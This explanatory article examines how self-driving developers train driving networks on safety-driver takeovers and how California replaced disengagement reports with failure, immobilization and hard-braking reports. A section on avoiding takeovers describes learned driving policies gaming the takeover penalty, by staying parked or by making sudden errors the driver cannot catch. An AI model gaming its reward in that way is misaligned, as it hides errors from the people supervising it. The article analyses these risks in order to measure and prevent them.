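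They assumed that drivers sometimes intervene too late and sometimes unnecessarily, so they built a set of alternative paths for each moment before a takeover. Five paths moved the driver's correction earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Another 128 came from the network, which proposes 32 paths at a time, and from random variations on those proposals.

A second network learned to score the paths. In ordinary driving, it learned to favour the candidate closest to what the car or driver had done. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson counted only a tenth as much, and the researchers added a loss of

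log(1 + exp(score of recorded path − average score of alternatives)),

using a form of average that gives more weight to high scores. This loss falls as the recorded path becomes less attractive than the alternatives, but it doesn't say which alternative is right. The scoring network has to work that out from the rest of its training.

Ren and colleagues replaced a recorded path only if it came from those six seconds and an alternative scored higher by a clear margin. They then retrained the planning part of the driving network on the revised paths and tested it in detailed reconstructions of other real takeover scenes, 587 of which gave valid results for every method. The table shows how often each version passed automated checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs.

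| Situation | Original network | Trained on recorded takeovers | Trained on revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 61% | 79% | 82% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 41% | 39% | 51% |
| Junction | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Left turn across traffic | 43% | 64% | 72% |
| **All scenes** | **71%** | **75%** | **82%** |

On net, copying the recorded takeovers helped with 26 more scenes, and revising them first helped with another 37. The slight declines for cut-ins (about five scenes) and obstacles (about one) could be chance.

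The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Overall success was 76% when the researchers moved corrections earlier in three steps and 81% when they did so in five, and they compared these settings on the benchmark used for the main results. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing a setting that happened to suit these scenes. The surrounding traffic also didn't react to the car, which makes the collision results less reliable.

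### What companies document

Companies publish much less about how they train on takeovers than about how many occur. Mehta and colleagues say that Nvidia analysed its records of takeovers and discomfort to improve perception, mapping and planning, but they don't describe training a network on the corrections. Waymo's published account also doesn't explain how its engineers used takeovers to improve its software.

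The British company Wayve described a more direct use in 2018. It used reinforcement learning to teach a car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The car earned reward for forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver intervened, so its total reward was in effect the distance it covered between interventions. The method needs no labels beyond the interventions. On one quiet road with one safety driver, longer distances probably meant better lane-keeping, but in a city the same reward would also depend on traffic and on who was supervising.

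The newer work has close links to carmakers. The study by Ren and colleagues lists a Changan address for a corresponding author, and Gao did the research on language warnings as an intern at Xiaomi. Ren and colleagues say companies could send networks trained by their method to customers' cars as software updates, but their results come from simulation.

### Takeovers as evidence about a reward

A different approach is to ask what the driver must value for the takeover to make sense. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a general framework for this in 2020 called reward-rational choice. It treats any human feedback as a choice among options, with the probability

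P(choice | reward) = exp(β × value of choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options.

The driver can either let the car continue or step in. The value of each option depends on the reward function that the learner is trying to infer. The parameter β sets how reliably the driver picks the better option, from choosing at random when β is zero to nearly always picking it when β is high. The learner starts with several possible reward functions and gives more weight to those under which the driver's choices were likely.

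Suppose a car is about to pull out at a junction. Going now is worth 1 unit for the time saved, minus w times the probability of a near miss. Taking over and waiting is worth 0. The driver thinks a near miss is 50 times as bad as the delay, so w is 50, and β is 2. If the true probability of a near miss is 1%, going is worth 0.5, and a driver who judges the risk correctly will take over with probability

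1 / (1 + exp(2 × 0.5)) = 27%.

Now suppose the driver has the same values but overestimates the risk as 4%. Going seems worth −1 to the driver, and the chance of a takeover rises to 88%. A learner built on the assumption that the driver knows the true risk attributes this 88% to the driver's values. Solving 1 − 0.01w = −1 then gives a w of 200.

The resulting car would pull out at a junction only when the chance of a near miss was below 0.5%, although the driver would accept anything below 2% if they knew the true figure. More takeovers from this driver wouldn't correct the error, because a driver who always overestimates risk fourfold behaves exactly like an accurate driver who cares four times as much about near misses. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as the driver's risk estimates for a set of clips with known outcomes.

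The effort term in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model accounts for one reason that takeover thresholds differ, but not for misjudged risk. Ren and colleagues combine takeovers from drivers and safety testers without a term for who was supervising. If cautious people make most of the takeovers, they also provide most of the corrections the network learns from, and it may become more hesitant than the average driver would like.

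### Which seconds to blame

The mistake that leads to a takeover usually has no precise time, even though the takeover itself does. Gao and colleagues apply the warning to the last second before the takeover, while Ren and colleagues treat the last six seconds as suspect. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor determines how much blame earlier actions receive. At ten steps a second, if the blame falls by 1% with each step back, an action taken six seconds before the takeover still gets 55% of the full blame. If it falls by 10% with each step, the same action gets about 0.2%.

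No single window suits every takeover. A car that misses a turn may have needed to change lanes 20 seconds earlier, so six seconds would be too short. When a driver takes over from a car that is behaving well, all six seconds are wrongly treated as suspect. The researchers' margin partly remedies this by leaving a recorded path alone unless an alternative looks clearly better. When they removed the margin and the six-second limit, the system replaced far more paths and success fell from 81% to 79%, a difference of about 12 scenes.

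A driver who brakes hard at the last moment shows the network how to escape from a bad position, and plain imitation lacks such examples. But a network that learns only from these corrections may also learn to wait until the last moment to brake.

Moving the correction earlier can produce a path that makes no sense. At 10 metres per second, a turn moved 2.5 seconds earlier begins 25 metres before the junction. Ren and colleagues found that some of their shifted paths left the road, so they rejected those that didn't roughly match the car's speed and direction and relied on the scoring network to avoid any remaining bad paths. Without the random variations on the network's own paths, success was 73%, barely above the original 71%.

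Even a prompt correction may not be good. *Q-OIL* found that people's corrections to robots were worse than their full demonstrations. The corrections also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side, although the two strategies succeeded about equally often. The paper's method treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. It gives the human's actions a small bonus, which matters less as interventions become rarer.

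Safety drivers sometimes respond to information that the network can't get. A driver may notice a pedestrian's expression or recognize a school at closing time when the car's cameras record nothing unusual. Training on the takeover then teaches the network a different response to what looks like the same scene. Gao and colleagues suspect that later rounds of training helped less for a similar reason: their supervising program had information that the network's single forward camera didn't capture.

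### What silence means

Most of a drive contains no takeovers, so a method that learns from undisturbed driving has far more data. Korkmaz and Bıyık found that a robot could learn from a handful of interventions if it also learned from the times when no one intervened.

The strength of that information depends on the driver. In the earlier invented example, the cautious driver misses only 16% of hazards, so when this driver does nothing, the odds that the encounter was hazardous fall to about a sixth of what they were. The relaxed driver misses half the hazards, so the odds only halve when this driver does nothing. A takeover by either driver is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by about 37 for the cautious driver and 370 for the relaxed one.

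Training methods rarely distinguish between safe driving and driving in which the safety driver missed a hazard. Ren and colleagues use normal autonomous driving as a positive example at full weight, so the system's response to a hazard the driver missed becomes an example of how to drive. HG-DAgger avoids this by discarding driving without takeovers, but loses the data that keeps a network's behaviour stable. If a company tested its drivers with staged hazards, it could give less weight to driving without takeovers when the driver is one who misses many hazards.

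### Avoiding takeovers instead of errors

RLIF and Wayve's early reward both train a network to avoid takeovers, but the easiest way to do that may not be to drive well. If interventions are penalized and nothing rewards progress, the best policy is to stay parked, as long as the safety driver doesn't intervene. Wayve avoided this by rewarding speed. Gao and colleagues had their program take over when a car got stuck in heavy traffic. With a rule that nudged stationary cars forward switched off, 9% of routes ran out of time after their training, compared with 12% for the original network.

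Mistakes that a driver can't catch are harder to deal with. Suppose a car makes 10 gradual errors, such as drifting towards the next lane, and its driver catches 9. After training, it makes 10 sudden errors instead, and the driver catches 2. The penalty for takeovers has fallen by 78%, but missed errors have risen from 1 to 8. The takeover data wouldn't show this change, because each missed error looks like acceptable driving.

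A robot that earns a bonus whenever a human steps in may learn to seek out situations that prompt help. The *Q-OIL* method prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's next action, while the other counts only success at the task and evaluates everything after that action. The bonus therefore does not make the mistake that prompted the help look attractive.

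Optimizing too hard for a learned score causes similar problems. When Ren and colleagues trained the driving network directly to maximize its score from the scoring network, the success rate was 77%, compared with 82% when they used the scores only to choose better examples. They suggest that direct training led the driving network to produce unfamiliar paths that the scoring network couldn't score reliably.

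One way to detect such shortcuts is to check whether takeovers fall without the driving becoming more timid. Among the trainee remote drivers studied by Hans and Adamy, takeovers became rarer with experience while average speed rose from 11 to 14 miles per hour. The trainees evidently weren't avoiding takeovers by driving more timidly, although they may have moved on to faster roads.

### Training gains and the takeover count

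If training on takeovers improves a network, the takeovers must contain some useful information, but most of them could still be unnecessary. A network can learn from noisy examples as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction. The method of Ren and colleagues also works partly by replacing recorded paths. It replaced 34% of the paths in the seconds before takeovers, but that isn't an estimate of how often the car was wrong, because other versions of the method replaced between 29% and 78% of the paths in the same kind of data.

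The original network's results are more informative. It passed the checks in 71% of the test scenes with nobody there to intervene, even though every scene came from a real takeover. That fits the earlier evidence that most takeovers don't prevent a collision. This doesn't mean 71% of the takeovers were needless, because a car can miss its turn or frighten a cyclist without hitting anything, and the researchers chose these scenes for their difficulty.

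A takeover count can track improvement poorly even when the supervisor is perfectly consistent, as the training rounds in the study by Liu and colleagues show. The program's takeovers produced 8,596 samples in the first round and 6,106 in the second. The number then hardly changed, with 5,799, 6,395 and 6,078 in the next three rounds, although the network's driving kept improving until the fourth. This is probably because a better network gets further along each route and so meets more situations in which it can fail. The study doesn't report takeovers per kilometre, which would help to test this explanation.

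It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the takeovers themselves. Ren and colleagues trained all the methods they compared on the same four million frames of takeover recordings, but they did not train a network on four million frames of equally difficult driving without takeovers. Mandlekar and colleagues found that interventions worked better than an equal amount of ordinary demonstration, but they tested only robot arms. The same comparison on the road would show whether a car has most to learn from the moments when a safety driver decides to step in.

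## Takeover counts as a regulatory measure

A company can use takeovers to improve its software even if many of them were unnecessary. A regulator has a harder job, because it must decide whether a company may test on public roads, remove its safety drivers or carry passengers. California collected disengagement counts for more than a decade while making such decisions, but it no longer collects them.

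### How California dropped the reports

The rules the DMV proposed on 25 April 2025 would have kept disengagement reports and also required companies to include their disengagements when applying to deploy their cars or expand driverless testing. The comment period ran until 9 June, and the DMV held a public hearing in San Francisco the next day.

The DMV changed its mind that December and released revised text in which reports of system failures would replace disengagement reports, as announced in California DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*. It revised the text again in January 2026, making what California DMV's *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period* (2026) describes as technical changes, including a later start for the new data. The DMV announced the final rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen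 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Most of the new reporting requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the requirements began in late August 2026. The last annual disengagement reports covered the period up to 30 November 2025, and the old rule ended before the next ones were due. Takeovers from the nearly nine months in between therefore seem to fall under neither system.

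In its final statement of reasons, the California DMV gives two explanations for the decision. One is that it no longer considers disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance, which is easy to defend. The other, that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", goes too far, since Google's filing for 2015 identified 13 takeovers that had probably kept a car from hitting something.

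The DMV's reasoning closely follows comments from the companies, which argued that disengagements, system failures and immobilized cars are all cases where the system stops driving, and that disengagements have the weakest connection to safety because drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons. But the old definition in the California Code of Regulations already covered only disengagements prompted by a detected failure or a safety need. The DMV could have answered much of the objection by clarifying and enforcing that definition.

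### The case against the count

Developers had complained about the measure for years. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in his 2020 essay *The Disengagement Myth* that disengagements don't show whether a car is ready for commercial service, partly because safety drivers also take over out of caution or courtesy. Waymo and Aurora also criticised the measure. All three companies had an interest in how the public judged them, but Cruise's reported rate was close to Waymo's at the time, so Vogt wasn't defending a poor ranking.

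Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has raised a different problem, which is that the count encourages companies to drive easy miles. A company that adds freeway miles to its downtown testing will raise its average miles per takeover without making the car any better at driving downtown.

More dangerously, the count can also discourage safety drivers from taking over when they are in doubt. In the invented example of the two drivers, a company that pressed the cautious driver to behave like the relaxed one would improve its score about thirteenfold but triple its missed hazards.

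These incentives depend on how much the number matters to the company. California never set a pass mark, so the pressure came mostly from press coverage, investors and rivals. The April 2025 draft proposed including disengagements in permit applications, which would have made the number matter much more. Koopman's argument is therefore stronger against that proposal, which California nearly adopted, than against the existing measure.

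### The case for keeping it

Supporters of the reports valued them mainly because the public had little other information. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, said years earlier that crash and disengagement reports gave people "a window into the state of self-driving technology". When the DMV proposed a standard form, the group expected it to make companies easier to compare. The form made the data tidier, but companies still decided which takeovers to report.

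San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency, which manages the city's streets and public transport, also asked for more data. In a June 2025 letter to the DMV, written on behalf of the police and fire departments too, it asked the state to keep publishing disengagements, miles, immobilizations and crashes, and to add the location of each event, so that independent researchers could study them (SFMTA, 2025). It also asked the DMV to separate mileage reports from disengagement reports. This was a useful precaution, because calculating any rate requires a mileage total, even if the disengagement count changes or is dropped.

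The county's transportation planning agency, SFCTA, went further. Its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) proposed disengagement rates as one of five minimum measures, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilizations. It pointed out that the draft regulations asked for collisions over 12 months but miles over the whole life of a permit, so the two figures couldn't be used to calculate a collision rate. The agency also wanted the same reporting for test and commercial cars. A 2024 bill would have required this for disengagements but was vetoed, which SFCTA attributes to concerns about the timetable.

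The last set of reports shows why people wanted the data and how easily they could misread it. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* compares three developers.

| Company, year to November 2025 | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
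| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The headline presents Nuro's average of 700 miles between disengagements as a limit. If the disengagements happened at random, about a third of the gaps between them would have been longer than that. Differences in how the companies define disengagements and in the roads they drive on also complicate the comparison with Waymo and Zoox.

Nuro's change from the year before is more informative. In the earlier year, it reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles. At that rate it would have had about 77 the following year, but it had 244. Chance can't explain the increase, but new vehicles, harder routes, stricter instructions to drivers or worse software could. A regulator would have good reason to ask which of these was responsible, particularly as Nuro was preparing to launch a robotaxi service with Uber.

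### What companies report now

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the legal text of the testing rules, replaces the annual disengagement report with several narrower ones.

| Measure | Type of testing | What companies report |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | With a safety driver | Each takeover in response to a failure |
| Immobilizations | Driverless | Each time a car gets stuck in a travel lane and needs a person to move it |
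| Hard braking | Both | Sharp braking by the system on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more |
| Miles | Both | Autonomous miles for each vehicle |
| Crashes | Both | The full federal crash report for each reportable crash in California |

Companies report most of these monthly during testing and file their data quarterly once they deploy, so the new rules cover some commercial driving that the old disengagement reports left out. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's rules don't change the California Public Utilities Commission's own requirements for robotaxi companies.

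The California DMV requires companies to report every failure that led to a takeover "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't use harmless simulated replays to filter out failures, as Waymo did with its disengagements. Each report contains the date, time, location and causes of the failure, but not who noticed the problem first, which software version was running or what the company had told its drivers.

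An immobilization is roughly the driverless equivalent of a takeover. If a test car freezes at a junction, its safety driver can move it within seconds, but a driverless car may sit there until help arrives. The company must report how long the car was stopped, how people tried to move it, whether it blocked emergency vehicles or railway tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other.

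In December 2025, San Francisco objected that the definition gave companies too much discretion. The definition covers only cars stopped in an active travel lane, and SFMTA's *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) asks who decides whether a lane is "active". It also warns that a company might not count a car as unable to continue while it waits for remote help, even if the wait lasts half an hour. The city's emergency services had seen staff take as long as 90 minutes to reach stuck cars.

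Hard braking has the most exact definition. A company must report an event when the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Braking at exactly that rate for half a second would slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake a little harder or longer to qualify. The report includes what the system identified as the obstacle, how far away it was and how fast the car was approaching it.

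One possible answer is "no recognized object". A cluster of those answers would suggest that the car was braking for nothing, which is poor driving but may involve no malfunction. The measure also depends less on the safety driver's temperament than a takeover count does, though a driver who brakes before the system does still keeps the event out of the data. The measure also misses cases where the car fails to brake at all.

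The 35-mile-per-hour threshold creates a larger gap in reporting. According to SFMTA, almost no roads in San Francisco other than freeways have speed limits that high, so companies would probably report no braking events from ordinary streets in the city where they had done most of their driving. Pedestrians and cyclists are common on those streets, and a collision below 35 miles per hour can kill them. SFMTA asked the DMV to include any hard braking that involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

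The California DMV defends the limit by arguing that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that reporting every benign manoeuvre could mislead the public. This reasoning makes sense if the concern is rear-end crashes, but less so if it is cars that notice pedestrians late. San Francisco itself accepted that hard braking can reflect either excellent driving or a failure to drive defensively, so counting it has the same main weakness as counting takeovers.

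Police officers also provide evidence. From 1 July 2026 they can issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an autonomous car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. An officer's judgment doesn't depend on the company's definitions or on how nervous a safety driver is. But SFMTA expects the form to discourage officers from issuing notices, because it relies heavily on a written narrative and might require a trip back to the station.

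### What the new definition leaves out

Whether the failure reports can replace disengagement reports depends on what counts as a failure. The California DMV defines a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" as a malfunction in the ADS or another part of the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

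The first sentence closely matches the international standard reproduced in FAME's *DDT performance-relevant system failure* (2025), and both require a malfunction. California added the second sentence, and the scope of the rule may depend on it.

On a narrow reading, the addition only gives examples of malfunctions. A dirty camera that halves how far the car can see is a failure, even though the car can still drive. But if a car working exactly as its engineers built it starts a left turn into a gap most people would pass up, and the safety driver brakes, the company doesn't have to report the takeover, because nothing has malfunctioned.

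On a broad reading, any driving bad enough to need correction is "degraded". California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) gives this reading some support. It lists nine causes, including the actions of other road users, construction and the weather. Rain can blind a sensor, but it is hard to see how another driver's lane change could cause a malfunction. The DMV may therefore have meant to include ordinary driving difficulties, or it may have carried over categories from the old reports without much thought.

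The narrow reading seems better because "degraded" implies a fall from a normal level, and a car that always turns too tightly is performing at its normal level. The California DMV also says that it wants to focus on "system reliability and safety-critical failures" and that takeovers no longer count unless they respond to a failure. But its explanation refers to "a malfunction or degradation", which leaves some room for the broader reading.

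| Takeover | Old rule | New rule, on the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A camera stops working | Reportable | Reportable |
| Dirt on a sensor shortens its range, and the car drifts | Reportable | Reportable |
| The car starts a legal but badly judged left turn | Reportable if safety required the takeover | Not reportable |
| The car slows for a pedestrian who isn't crossing | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |

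The choice of reading could change the totals several times over. In the study of California's 2021 disengagements, 14% came from faults and 69% from poor driving without a malfunction. With that mix, a company that once reported 200 disengagements might now report 28 failures if it counts only faults, or 166 if it also counts poor driving. A drop from the old totals to the new ones is therefore not evidence of progress.

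Even the narrow reading is ambiguous, because it requires the safety driver to have taken over "in response to" a failure. Suppose a driver brakes because the car is following too closely, and engineers discover a week later that a radar was misaligned. The driver was responding to how the car drove and didn't know about the radar. A cautious company would report the event, but the text doesn't clearly require it to.

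San Francisco didn't necessarily oppose replacing the old reports, but SFMTA called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement". It also complained that it couldn't review the data forms the DMV was relying on for consistency. The failure form, which is now public, standardises the list of causes but leaves companies to decide whether an event was a failure.

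The city's motorcycle and traffic officers told the agency that autonomous cars frequently pull around them when they try to close a lane. During escorts for visiting dignitaries, officers have had to park a motorcycle in front of each autonomous car to keep it still. A car that drives around an officer may not crash, brake hard, get stuck or malfunction, so the incident could fall outside every reporting category. A safety driver would probably take over in that situation, and under the old rule the company would arguably have had to report the takeover. An officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance in such cases, if there is time to write one.

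The DMV can still demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data, braking and steering commands, and camera footage from before any reported failure. It can also request information about other incidents that break the law or pose an unreasonable risk. These are stronger investigative tools than a takeover count, but the DMV can use them on a badly judged turn only if it learns of the turn, and the new failure reports may not mention it.

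### After the safety driver leaves

Once a company removes its safety drivers, people can still help its cars remotely. A takeover by a remote driver is much like one by a safety driver. Remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving itself, happens far more often and is harder to interpret.

The two records can differ widely, as they did at Cruise. In November 2023, at the end of the year in which Cruise reported no disengagements, The New York Times reported that the company's staff had been assisting its driverless cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied that the figure measured how often cars opened a session with a remote assistant. He said they often did so before it was clear they needed help, and many sessions resolved themselves before anyone looked. He said the cars were under remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

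If the reported rate held all year, Cruise's 2.1 million driverless test miles involved at least 400,000 sessions. Neither that number nor the zero is a count of the cars' mistakes.

Safety drivers judge when to take over, but software largely determines when a car requests remote assistance. Engineers can halve the number of requests by raising the level of uncertainty that triggers one, without improving the car's driving. A car that is wrong but confident sends no request, so the count may miss the most dangerous errors. A company that wanted a low rate would also have a reason to let its cars keep driving when uncertain instead of requesting help.

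A more useful record would note what happened after each request. If a remote assistant approves the car's plan, the request probably reflects caution. If the assistant rejects the plan, the event is closer to a takeover, because a person has disagreed with the system. The record would also include how long the car waited, since it may block a junction for two minutes before receiving a correct answer.

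California's testing rules don't require a monthly count of remote assistance requests, but a company applying for driverless testing must describe what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum communication delays. State law also requires companies to connect emergency officials to a remote worker within 30 seconds, and SFMTA asked for monthly figures on how many calls met that limit. Those figures would be hard to manipulate through definitions, because they depend only on when each call began and when a remote worker answered.

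### Other regimes

Federal regulators in the United States collect crash reports from automated cars but do not require a takeover count. The Department of Transportation decided in 2025 to keep its crash-reporting order, though Consumer Reports objected to new exemptions in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. California's rules now rely on the June 2025 version of that order for crash data, including its exemptions, and the DMV will continue to apply that version even if the federal government cancels the order.

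International rules require takeovers to be recorded but do not rate systems by them. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that stores each request for the driver to take over and each time the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-relevant events after approval, which also emphasizes what happened more than how often somebody intervened.

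Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to addressing misalignment directly. Its safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". A badly judged left turn could count against a car under that standard even if every component worked. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how inspectors will apply the standard.

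In China, developers and reviewers of driver-assistance systems often quote miles per intervention (MPI). This measure has the same weaknesses as the Tesla owners' figures. A carmaker can use it to track its own progress on a fixed route, but a buyer can't reliably use it to choose between brands.

### Uses a regulator could defend

A regulator could reasonably use takeovers to audit one company over time. It would need the software version, the type of road and the instructions to drivers for each period, so that it could tell whether the count changed because the system drove better or because the testing changed. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), California already collects the software version on its new application forms so that the department can track risks from particular versions. Adding the version to each takeover record would cost companies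 very little.

A sudden change could also trigger an inquiry, as Nuro's threefold increase might have done. The company would have to explain the change, and the regulator could review recordings before deciding whether anything was wrong. A sharp fall deserves the same attention as a rise, since drivers may have become less watchful or the company may have changed what it counts. The regulator should not automatically penalize either, so that companies have little incentive to hide takeovers.

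Takeover counts would be most useful to a regulator if outsiders reviewed a random sample of the takeovers. The company would log every takeover, including routine ones, and the regulator would choose which recordings to examine. Reviewers wouldn't need to know which company or software version they were watching. If they judged 20 of 200 takeovers necessary, the true share would probably be between about 6% and 15%. That is precise enough to show whether necessary takeovers are rare or common, and the regulator wouldn't have to rely on the company's own labels.

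The sample should include stretches of driving in which nobody took over, because hazards that the safety driver missed can be found only there. The DMV already has the authority to consult outside experts on a company's safety case, which is its structured argument that the car is safe enough. Letting these experts review recordings too would raise privacy and trade-secret questions, but California's rules already include a procedure for protecting confidential information.

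Rankings are much harder to defend. Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, about three times Waymo's 19,234, but Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements. Chance alone gives it a range of roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Waymo's rate is outside that range, so the difference would probably persist with more driving. But more driving wouldn't show whether the difference came from the software, the streets, the drivers or the definition of a disengagement.

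A pass mark would be worse, because a company could pass or fail by chance. The April 2025 draft let a company move from one stage of testing to the next after 50,000 autonomous miles. SFCTA calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 25 miles a day, could cover that distance in 20 days. Suppose the DMV had allowed at most two disengagements in those 50,000 miles. A company whose true rate exactly met that standard, at one disengagement every 25,000 miles, would fail about a third of the time. A company with one every 10,000 miles would still pass about one time in eight.

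Requiring a million miles, as the agency proposed, would greatly reduce the role of luck, but safety drivers would still have an incentive to avoid taking over. A driver whose car had used up its allowance would know that the company could lose its permit after one more takeover, and would have to decide in a second or two whether the car ahead was really going to stop.
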